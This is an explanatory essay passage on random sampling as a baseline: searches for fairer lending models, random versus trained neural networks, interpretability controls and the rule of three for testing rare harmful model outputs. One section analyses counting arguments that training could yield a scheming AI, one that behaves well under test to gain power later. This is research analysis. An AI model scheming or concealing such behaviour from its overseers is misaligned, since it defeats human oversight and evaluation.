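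Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to lending. First, the 20-point spread pools models from 45 subsamples, whereas a lender has one dataset and may see less variation. Second, none of the three tasks was to predict repayment. The mortgage models predicted whether an earlier lender had granted the loan. A model that copied past discrimination would therefore count as accurate, which is another example of the Narcissus effect.

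### What a failed random search proves

As with share portfolios, failing to find a better model at random does little to show that none exists. If one model in 100,000 from some recipe has half the usual gap, the chance of finding at least one in 1,000 independent draws is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would require about 300,000 draws. More draws will not help if the recipe cannot produce such a model.

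Hays and colleagues ask a more modest question, which is whether the next draw is worth paying for. After t models, they prove, the chance that another draw from the same recipe beats the best so far is at most

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

with 95 per cent confidence. For 100 models this is 7.4 per cent. Had the lender fixed the number at 100 beforehand, 3.0 per cent would do. The higher figure pays for the freedom to look at every result and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound.

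A new model cannot remove more than the remaining gap. If the best model so far has a gap of 15 points, the expected gain from the next one is at most 7.4 per cent of 15, or about 1.1 points. After 1,000 models, the expected gain is at most 0.15 points. The lender stops when this upper bound, multiplied by the value it places on closing the gap by one point, is less than the cost of training another model. In the experiments, the true expected gain had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models.

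Hays and colleagues put the cost of training in these experiments at roughly $0.00004 per model, so even 300,000 models would cost about $12. They caution that real lenders train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, where each model costs much more to train and retraining probably changes it less.

The 95 per cent guarantee also rests on an assumption about measurement error, because a lender can measure each model's gap only on a finite sample. In tests with realistic samples, the bound failed in 16 to 38 per cent of runs for the standard methods on the employment data, though it held on the mortgage data. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial test set-up, in which a limited pool of models stands in for all possible ones. That may be right, but a test without this flaw should confirm the 95 per cent figure before anyone relies on it.

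### How to prove that no better model exists

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses optimisation instead of random draws to search the *linear models*. These models multiply each of an applicant's features by a weight and approve the applicant if the sum is high enough. Logistic regression with a fixed cut-off is one example.

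For each applicant in the audit data, a variable is 1 if the candidate model decides wrongly and 0 if it decides correctly. The candidate must not deny a larger share of applicants who would repay, or approve a larger share of those who would default, than the lender's own model does. Within those limits, a program called a solver looks for the weights that minimise the difference between groups in the share of applicants who would repay but are denied.

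The solver can rule out models without examining each one. It first solves an easier problem in which each variable may take any value between 0 and 1, as if a decision could be one third wrong. This problem still allows every real model, so its smallest gap can't be larger than the smallest real one. The solver then splits the problem in two, with a certain applicant decided correctly in one branch and wrongly in the other, and repeats this within each branch. If it has already found a model with a gap of 3 points, and the easier version of some branch can't get below 4, it discards every model in that branch. When no remaining branch could contain a model with a smaller gap than the best one found, that model is provably the best.

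Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, each limited to one hour, on three datasets: home-equity borrowers from the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 German borrowers, and US incomes. The lender's model was either a logistic regression or a random forest, under three sets of economic conditions. The search found a model with a smaller gap every time, and in 14 audits the solver certified that model as the best possible.

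Those 14 certificates are less impressive than they sound. The search reduced the gap to 0.0 in exactly 14 audits, and a gap of zero needs no elaborate proof because no gap can be smaller. The four audits that ended with a gap above zero are presumably the ones without a certificate. In one of them, on the FICO data, the search reduced the gap from 13.9 to 3.3 points before running out of time. A lender who wants to defend a remaining gap needs a proof that it cannot shrink further, and the experiments don't show the solver completing one.

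On the German data, no linear model matched the random forest's error rates closely enough to count as an alternative. But this shows only that linear models are worse than the forest on those data, and a fairer forest might exist. Gillis and colleagues say that proving one class of models contains no fairer alternative doesn't rule out alternatives that use another class, additional features or a different outcome to predict. Such a proof also applies to only one measure of disparity. A lender could choose a measure on which no alternative beats its model, and they warn about this kind of manipulation.

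Even so, optimisation is better than random sampling for determining whether a less discriminatory model exists. It can find rare alternatives, as Ford and Spiwak's directed search can for district maps. Unlike a random sample, it also provides a lower bound, which limits how much better any undiscovered model could be.

### Models that are fairer only on paper

An applicant's lawyers can nearly always find a model that beats the lender's on past data. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid, and everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but it is useless. One could try to ban such rules, but Laufer and colleagues see no clear line between this one and an ordinary flexible model that has memorised its training data.

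They also calculate how useful a model must be before closing the gap in approval rates necessarily makes it less useful. Usefulness here is the share of good borrowers approved minus the share of defaulters approved. For example, if 400 of the 500 applicants in one group and 300 of the 500 in another would repay, a perfect model scores 1 and leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. Denying 100 good borrowers in the first group closes the gap and lowers the score to 600/700, or 0.857. Any model that scores less than 0.857 on these data therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. Real models usually score far below such thresholds. The logistic regression that Gillis and colleagues audited on the FICO data scored about 0.38.

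Constructing the rival, however, requires knowing who will repay. A lender knows only applicants' features, so it may be unable to build a rival that exists in theory. Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a fairer model exists is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They consider this a weak excuse for lenders, because an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest gap if the lender has full information about the population.

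Gillis and colleagues checked their alternatives on applicants whom the search had not used. In 15 of 18 audits the gap was still smaller than the lender's. Three of the audits went as follows, with the lender's figure before each arrow and the alternative's after it:

| Audit | Gap on the audit data (points) | Gap on held-out applicants (points) | Defaulters approved, held-out applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
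| FICO, logistic regression | 13.9 → 3.3 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German, logistic regression | 12.3 → 0.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| German, random forest, fewer people repaying | 9.8 → 0.0 | 10.5 → 13.4 | 57.4% → 72.1% |

The last column matters as much as the gap. In all 12 audits of the FICO and German data, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters among held-out applicants than the lender's model did. The search had ruled this out on the audit data, apart from a small allowance in some audits. The difference is small for the FICO logistic model, but so large for the German models that no lender would accept the alternative as equally good. The German audit data covered about 200 people described by 56 features, so the solver could easily fit patterns specific to those people.

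Random search has the same problem, because the model with the smallest measured gap probably got there partly by chance. Suppose that 1,000 models all have a true approval gap of 10 percentage points, and a lender measures each on 500 people per group, about half of whom it approves. The standard error of each measured gap is about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 1,000 measurements would be close to zero, and the lender would wrongly conclude that it had eliminated the gap. In practice, models tested on the same people have similar measurement errors, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with the number of models tried.

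To test how much of the gain is real, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models per recipe, repeatedly drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people and measured its gap on another. On the income data, every recipe produced a real reduction. For random forests it was 0.6 points when only the seed changed and 1.0 when the training data were resampled, and usefulness rose slightly in both cases; for decision trees it was 4.5 points. On the German data, no reduction was statistically significant, and the chosen model was the fairest of its 100 only about 1 per cent of the time, no better than picking at random.

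They conclude that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be *projected* to do better on future applicants, and should be wary if it is much more complex than the lender's model. They also argue that liability for past decisions should depend on the data the lender had at the time. Otherwise, a plaintiff could wait for later applications and then choose whichever model happened to turn out fairer, from among models that had looked identical.

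### US law in late 2026

Whether a lender must search for less discriminatory models now depends on the kind of loan. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the bureau reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex as covering only intentional discrimination. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender deliberately designs or uses it as a proxy for a protected trait.

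The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, which welcomes the rule and gives its effective date as 21 July, explains that the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Act in 2015. Mortgage lenders and others whose loans are secured on a home therefore still face these claims. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

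Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of these claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Private plaintiffs can still sue, and National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* mentions a federal appeals court that let a disparate impact suit against a credit union proceed. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the CFPB's rule in federal court, so the position may change again (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

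The CFPB worries that liability for effects may push lenders to consider race, which could violate the Constitution. This concern applies directly to model searches, because a lender who trains 1,000 models without data on race and then picks the one with the smallest racial gap has used race to choose the model, but not in any individual decision. *Callais* left open a similar question about mapmakers who draw district maps without considering race and then choose among them by racial make-up.

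### How much search is enough

Lenders complain that the duty has no limit. Hays and colleagues quote Richard Pace, who blogs about financial services and wrote that it is "unclear how much resources, time, and effort are expected". The Department of Housing and Urban Development has not clarified the limit. In 2020 it said that firms need not accept an alternative with materially greater costs, and in 2023 it said that some added cost does not rule out an alternative.

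*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that lenders should have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. A lender can hardly call a gap between groups necessary if a reasonable effort would have uncovered an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The paper places the duty on lenders because plaintiffs are poorly placed to find out whether alternatives exist. Given the German results, its claim that an alternative exists in nearly all cases is safer for past data than for future applicants.

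Firms differ widely in how thoroughly they search. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people in the field, found that some firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or 2 per cent of the best performance. Others do much less, and interviewees complained that regulators had never given concrete guidance. The lender Upstart says in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* that its own search has been a priority since the company began and is a key part of complying with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's new reading of the Act weakens compliance as a reason to search.

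The burden of proof may matter more than the number of models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that a less discriminatory alternative does not exist. With little data, the test will seldom reject that hypothesis, so a lender with poor records would tend to pass.

The number of random draws is a poor measure of search effort. On the mortgage data, changing the type of model or adding Fairlearn moved the average gap by several points, while the expected gain from one more draw from the same recipe soon fell to almost nothing. A reasonable search would therefore include several types of model and at least one method designed to improve fairness, and would test the selected model on applicants who were not used to select it.

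Random draws can still show how much a lender values narrowing the gap. Suppose that each model costs $50 to train, and that a lender using the stopping rule of Hays and colleagues stops searching when the next model might still narrow the gap by 1.1 points. The lender has valued a one-point reduction at no more than about $45, and a regulator can ask whether that is reasonable.

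## Random neural networks as a comparison for trained ones

A lender that retrains its model with new random seeds gets a different model each time, but they all come from the same training method. To see what the method contributes, the lender could compare them with models that fit the same data without any training.

Comparison with random alternatives is most interesting for neural networks, because fitting the data leaves so much about them undecided. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using *weights*, numbers that training adjusts. Modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so many settings of the weights fit every example but fail on new ones. The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. It usually produces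 networks that *generalise*, meaning they also do well on new examples of the same kind. SGD may be biased towards such networks, or it may be that most networks that fit the data generalise, so almost any method would find one.

### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the second explanation with a simple program called *guess-and-check*. It draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly. If the network doesn't, the program discards it and draws another.

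Chiang and colleagues used pairs of classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network was a version of LeNet, an image classifier from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 weights. They fitted it to between 2 and 32 training images and tested it on 10,000 others. The network can classify every training image correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet networks found by guess-and-check did about as well on the test images as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume of the space of weights than those that generalise badly.

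The reported similarity is only between networks with similar losses. A network's *loss* measures its error and also takes its confidence into account, so it can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues concede that SGD would do "much much better" without the restriction to similar losses, because most of the random networks have high losses. But reaching a low loss is part of what SGD does, so this restriction may remove some of the effect under test, as fixing the species totals can remove the effect of competition.

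*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a second problem, which is that the comparison depends on the size of SGD's starting weights. The study fitted 2,000 networks by SGD and 2,000 by random sampling to the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on the test images and the random ones 82.8 per cent. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent. Smaller weights did not improve the random networks, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of such a network changes the size of its outputs but not which class it predicts.

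Large starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large outputs. Once a network with large outputs classifies every training image correctly, its loss is already close to zero, so SGD barely changes it after that. The original experiment had in effect compared random networks with barely trained ones. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, and SGD improved nearly all of them. So with 16 training images, the networks that generalise best occupy only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the data.

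Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD's results but left those of the random networks about the same, so the benefit of width came from the training method. Making it deeper generally worsened the random networks' results, while SGD's stayed level or also fell, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random networks also improve with width, but that finding depended on how they normalised the loss before comparing networks. Peleg and Hein found the opposite trend with another normalisation.

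Guess-and-check can't handle many more images than this. A classifier that tosses a coin for each image fits 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Random networks don't follow these odds exactly, but the number of attempts needed to find one that fits also grows exponentially with the number of images.

### An indirect estimate with 10,000 images

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) sampled the predictions of random networks that fit the training data without guessing or finding those networks' weights. If a very wide network has random weights, its outputs on any set of images approximately follow a bell curve in many dimensions, called a *Gaussian process*. One can calculate the shape of this curve from the architecture, and standard formulas then give the distribution of outputs on new images, given the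 training labels. The team sampled from this distribution.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks with SGD to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images, and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, functions. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the random networks. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture, rather than SGD, is the main reason networks generalise.

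The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Two methods that each make fewer than two errors per 100 images can differ only on images that are hard to classify. If five images were hard and the rest easy, there would be only 32 likely functions. Neither count explains why the random networks were as accurate as the trained ones.

The main weakness is the approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein say it therefore does not apply to practical ones. The two studies also use very different amounts of data. In one of Mingard and colleagues' smaller experiments, with 301 training examples of radar signals from the upper atmosphere, the trained networks did slightly better, with an average error of 4.59 per cent against 5.41 per cent.

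### Does the advantage of training shrink with more data?

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains most of the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights are each +1 or −1, so the "volume" of a kind of network is the number of weight settings that produce it. To count networks far too rare to find by random guessing, they used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which physicists invented to count a system's states at each energy level.

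The algorithm walks from network to network by flipping a few weights at a time, and records the accuracy of each network on the training images and on the test images. Let g be its current estimate of how many networks have a given pair of accuracies. It accepts a proposed move with probability

min(1, g(current pair)/g(proposed pair)).

After every step, the algorithm multiplies its estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f greater than 1. This makes it less likely to return to common kinds of network and more likely to reach rare ones. When it has visited all the pairs about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and starts the next round. The final estimates of g show how the networks that fit all the training data are spread over the possible test accuracies.

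Pakman and colleagues compared SGD with typical random networks using 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes, on two datasets and three architectures with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights. SGD's advantage generally shrank as the data grew. This fits the earlier results, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Mingard and colleagues used 10,000. It also fits a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues (a different Yang from the one whose team reworded medical questions), which Pakman and colleagues describe. That study used methods from molecular dynamics and larger datasets, and often found that typical networks with low training loss did as well as carefully trained ones or better, though in one example the effect disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

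Six hundred images is still very few, and networks with two-valued weights are unusual. Pakman and colleagues also had to restrict the walk to a range of accuracies chosen by trial and error. Their results support a trend but don't show where it ends for the networks that companies deploy.

### Why random weights can favour simple functions

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove that a network with random weights (the *student*) generalises if it fits the training examples and a smaller network (the *teacher*) could have produced the labels.

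Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Guess-and-check will hit on such a student after about 1/p guesses on average, and it stops there if it hasn't already stopped. So it is effectively choosing from a list of about 1/p networks, drawn before anyone looked at the data. A network that errs on more than a share ε of new examples has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^N of getting N random training examples right. A modest N therefore eliminates all the bad networks on the list. More exactly, if p is below one half and δ below one fifth, the student's error rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever N exceeds

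(−log p + 3 log(2/δ))/ε.

Redundancy makes p much larger than the number of weights would suggest. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has one layer of 5 neurons, the student has one layer of 1,000, and each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero, with equal probability. The student has 101,000 weights. It copies the teacher if five of its neurons have the teacher's 505 weights and the outgoing weights of the other 995 are zero. The incoming weights of those 995 neurons can be anything, because nothing they compute reaches the output. Only 1,500 weights have to be right, so p is at least 16^−1500. By the formula, about 41,700 examples are enough for an error rate below 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability. A standard bound that counts all 101,000 weights would require about 2.8 million.

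The proof for deep networks requires weights with a limited set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends it to continuous weights. There, the student has zero probability of copying the teacher exactly and only has to come close. The paper also shows that a random network can still generalise after fitting some deliberately corrupted labels, though the bound gets worse as the number of these labels rises.

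Both theorems show that a helpful bias in the training method isn't necessary when a small enough teacher exists and there is enough data. They don't show that SGD picks networks at random. Without those conditions, guessing can do worse than training. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of neural networks. In that setting, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper, whereas in Peleg and Hein's experiments width made little difference and depth made the results worse.

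### One unit and three answers

All these results depend on drawing weights at random and not functions. A single artificial neuron with two inputs shows how much this matters. It outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

and 0 otherwise. The two weights are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. The only training example says that the unit must output 1 on the input (1,0), so w₁ must be positive. The question is what it will output on (1,1).

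On (0,0) the unit always outputs 0. That leaves two inputs open, (0,1) and (1,1), and four ways to fill in the truth table:

| Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Weights that do this | Share if weights are drawn | Share if expressible functions count equally | Share if truth tables count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | w₂ positive | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | w₂ negative, smaller in size than w₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
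| 0 | 0 | w₂ negative, larger in size than w₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Summing the rows with a 1 in the second column gives a probability of 3/4, 2/3 or 1/2 that the unit outputs 1 on (1,1), depending on the distribution. The data are the same in each case, and all three distributions are arguably neutral, as in Bertrand's chord paradox. Drawing weights at random favours functions that many weight settings produce, much as drawing spanning trees at random favours district maps that many trees produce.

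Even "draw the weights at random" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify the distribution for each weight. If w₁ is uniform between −1 and 1 but w₂ is uniform between −10 and 10, a negative w₂ is usually larger in magnitude than w₁, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.525.

Training gives yet another answer. Since the second input is 0 in the only training example, SGD changes only w₁. If the unit begins with two weights from the same distribution, and training moves in tiny steps and stops as soon as the unit fits, the unit outputs 1 on (1,1) with probability 5/8. Half the runs start with a positive w₁ and stop immediately, and in these the probability is 3/4. The other half stop with w₁ just above zero, so the output depends on the sign of w₂ and the probability is 1/2. If training continues with the usual loss for classification, w₁ grows until it exceeds w₂ in size, and the unit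 always outputs 1 on (1,1). So "the training method" isn't a single thing to compare with random weights either, as Peleg and Hein found when they changed the starting weights.

### The counting argument about scheming

Some arguments about the dangers of AI also rely on a proportion in an imagined sample. In the general form that *counting arguments in ai safety* describes, we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

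The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed such an argument in a 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to scheme, because behaving well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal. A non-scheming AI needs a much more specific kind of motive. In the strict version of the argument, most goals that fit the training data therefore belong to schemers, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith gave more weight to a hazier version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it.

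Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks *overfit*, or do well on the training data and badly on anything new. Such a count gives the wrong prediction for Mingard and colleagues' experiment. Of the 2^100 ways to label their 100 test images, more than half contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about 1 in 10^25 contains three or fewer. Counting functions equally would therefore predict an error rate near 50 per cent, but SGD and random weights both gave less than 2 per cent.

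That convincingly refutes counting functions equally, and so refutes the strict argument if it counts goals that way. Defenders of counting usually reply that we should count weights instead. Counting then remains a viable method, since Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem shows that a count over weights need not predict overfitting. But the argument can no longer rely on schemers having more goals to choose from, because a large number of goals may occupy very little volume in weight space.

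The result is sensitive to how many weights each goal requires to have exactly the right value. Suppose that one benign goal and a million scheming ones all fit the training data, in a network with two-valued weights. If each scheming goal requires 10 more such weights than the benign goal does, each has 1/1,024 of the benign goal's volume, and together they have about 977 times its volume. If each requires 30 more, together they have less than a thousandth of its volume. Nobody knows how many more weights scheming goals require in a real model, or even whether they require more at all, since a benign goal such as "do what the developers would want in every situation" may be the more complicated one.

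A second reply is that networks avoid overfitting because engineers spent decades finding designs and methods that prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The random networks are evidence against part of this reply, because they generalised much better than chance without a clever training method. But people had still chosen their architecture and data, so success in preventing overfitting doesn't by itself carry over to scheming.

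The most important difference between overfitting and scheming is that overfitting shows up on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A schemer would do well on those examples because it plans to behave well wherever it might be under test. It could therefore count as a network that generalises perfectly in all the experiments and theorems above. Evidence that most networks that fit the training data generalise gives little information about which of them would behave differently in a situation that training never covered, like the input (1,1) for the single unit.

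Belrose and Pope have shown that the strict argument relies on an indefensible measure, but they haven't shown that schemers are rare under a better one. Carlsmith's hazy version is still a reason not to rule scheming out. It is weak evidence that scheming is likely, because "many ways" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to weigh them. The volume hypothesis is also a counting argument, but it has a stated measure and some experimental support.

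### What sampling networks could settle

For small networks, one could replace the argument with a measurement. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. If the agent were small enough, one could draw random networks that play the original game well and count how many go for the coin and how many go for the end of the level with the coin moved. Comparing the proportions with those among trained agents would show whether training favours one goal over the other.

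No such count is possible for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They estimate that random starting weights would land close enough to the trained model to behave almost identically about once in 10^360,000,000 draws. The estimate covers only the region around that one set of weights. Other regions may contain networks that are just as good, so the chance of drawing some good network is higher, but still far too small to find one by random sampling.

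Their method does allow comparisons between regions. It measures how far one can move from a trained network in random directions before the behaviour changes, and calculates a volume from those distances. In their experiments, networks that had overfitted were in smaller regions than networks that generalised well. One could compare a model trained to behave deceptively with an ordinary one in the same way, but this would give only the sizes of two regions. The total volume for each kind of model also depends on how many such regions there are.

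Even a perfect count over weights would predict the results of training only if training produces networks roughly in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks if taken strictly. They prefer a weaker version, in which training reaches separate low-loss regions in proportion to their volume but does not sample evenly within each one. A more direct way to find out how often a training method produces schemers would be to run it many times and examine the results, which requires no random networks. That is expensive for large models, and it requires a way to detect a model that is hiding its scheming. Sampling small networks, such as digit classifiers, is cheaper, but they are too simple to scheme.

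### Untrained networks as controls

Random networks are also useful without being fitted to any data. Researchers who use a tool to explain how a trained model works can run it on a null model as well, one that has random weights and has learned nothing. If the tool produces equally good explanations for both, a good explanation is not evidence that the tool has found something the trained model learned.

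Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018 with *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. Some methods produced nearly the same map after the team randomised the classifier's weights. Those maps probably traced edges in the image and revealed little about the classifier. Other methods passed the test, so it can distinguish between methods.

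*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this comparison to *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder takes the thousands of numbers inside a model at some point in a text and rewrites them as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. One feature might be active whenever the text mentions a city. To check whether a feature is meaningful, researchers show a second language model some passages where the feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. They then test whether the description predicts where else the feature will be active.

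In many settings, these scores were about as high for features from Pythia models with random weights as for features from the trained versions. This makes sense because much of the input's structure passes through a random network. Each word enters the model as its own list of numbers, and random weights scramble those lists without making them all alike. An autoencoder can therefore still find a feature that is active on the word "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" will predict very well when that feature is active.

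Equal scores don't show that the two sets of features are equally informative. A trained model may have features for sarcasm or for errors in computer code where an untrained one has features for single words, and a score that rewards any predictable feature can be the same for both. So the finding is a reason to doubt the score as evidence of learned structure, and a much weaker reason to doubt the trained model's features. To defend those features, a researcher needs a statistic on which trained models score higher than random ones, such as how abstract the features are.

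The analyst also has to decide whether to randomise every weight or keep the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and randomise only the rest. The first control removes everything the model learned, while the second removes only what it learned about combining words. If a tool scores higher on the trained model than on the first control, but not higher than on the second, it has probably found facts about the vocabulary. Ecologists face a similar choice when they decide which totals to fix, but here the analyst can run both controls and knows exactly what each one removes.

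*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the tool instead of the model. It compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some of the normally trained parts are fixed at random values. The random versions scored close to the ordinary ones on several standard tests. The two controls detect different faults, so a tool could pass either one and fail the other. Testing a tool on an untrained model shows whether it reports learned structure where there is none. Comparing an autoencoder with a partly random version shows whether fitting it to the model's activity improves its score.

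## Random tests and rare dangerous behaviour

Nobody can count the schemers among random networks the size of a language model, so developers look for dangerous behaviour in the models they have trained. They give a model hundreds or thousands of tasks and record how often it does something harmful, such as explaining how to make a poison or breaking into a computer. The worst behaviours may be too rare to appear in a test of that size but still happen every day once the public uses the model.

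### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each test, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tests we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1 per cent. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals used for certificates of unbiased behaviour give about 3.7/n, because they allow only 2.5 per cent for each tail.)

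Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million clean tests. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound still allows 1,000 failures a day. To promise no more than one a day on average, the developer would need three billion clean tests. After three million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next three million uses could still be 95 per cent, and a model with a billion daily uses reaches that number in about four minutes.

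The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. It has to be well below the bound for the model to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails once in a million uses passes all three million tests only 5 per cent of the time, while one that fails once in ten million passes 74 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the developer will usually retrain it, and the tests the old version passed no longer count.

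### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers dealt with such low failure rates long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit fails about once in 10^10 hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

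They also examined a shortcut in which testers fix each bug as it appears, measure how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concluded that testers can justify only "relatively modest" claims.

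Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

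Language models are easier to test than cars or aeroplanes, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a short question costs one cent to ask and mark, three million cost $30,000. But an *agent*, a model that works through a long task on its own with tools such as a web browser, may run for hours. At $100 a run, three million runs would cost $300 million. Developers can afford the number of tests the rule of three requires for chat questions, but hardly for agents, which can do more damage.

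### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test that records only whether a model gave a harmful answer doesn't show how likely that answer was. Of two prompts that the model refuses, one might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence.

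Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. It is roughly the risk of the most dangerous prompt in a sample of n. To forecast it for a large n from a small sample, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. They then look at S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, and assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

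log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should reach,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability:

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

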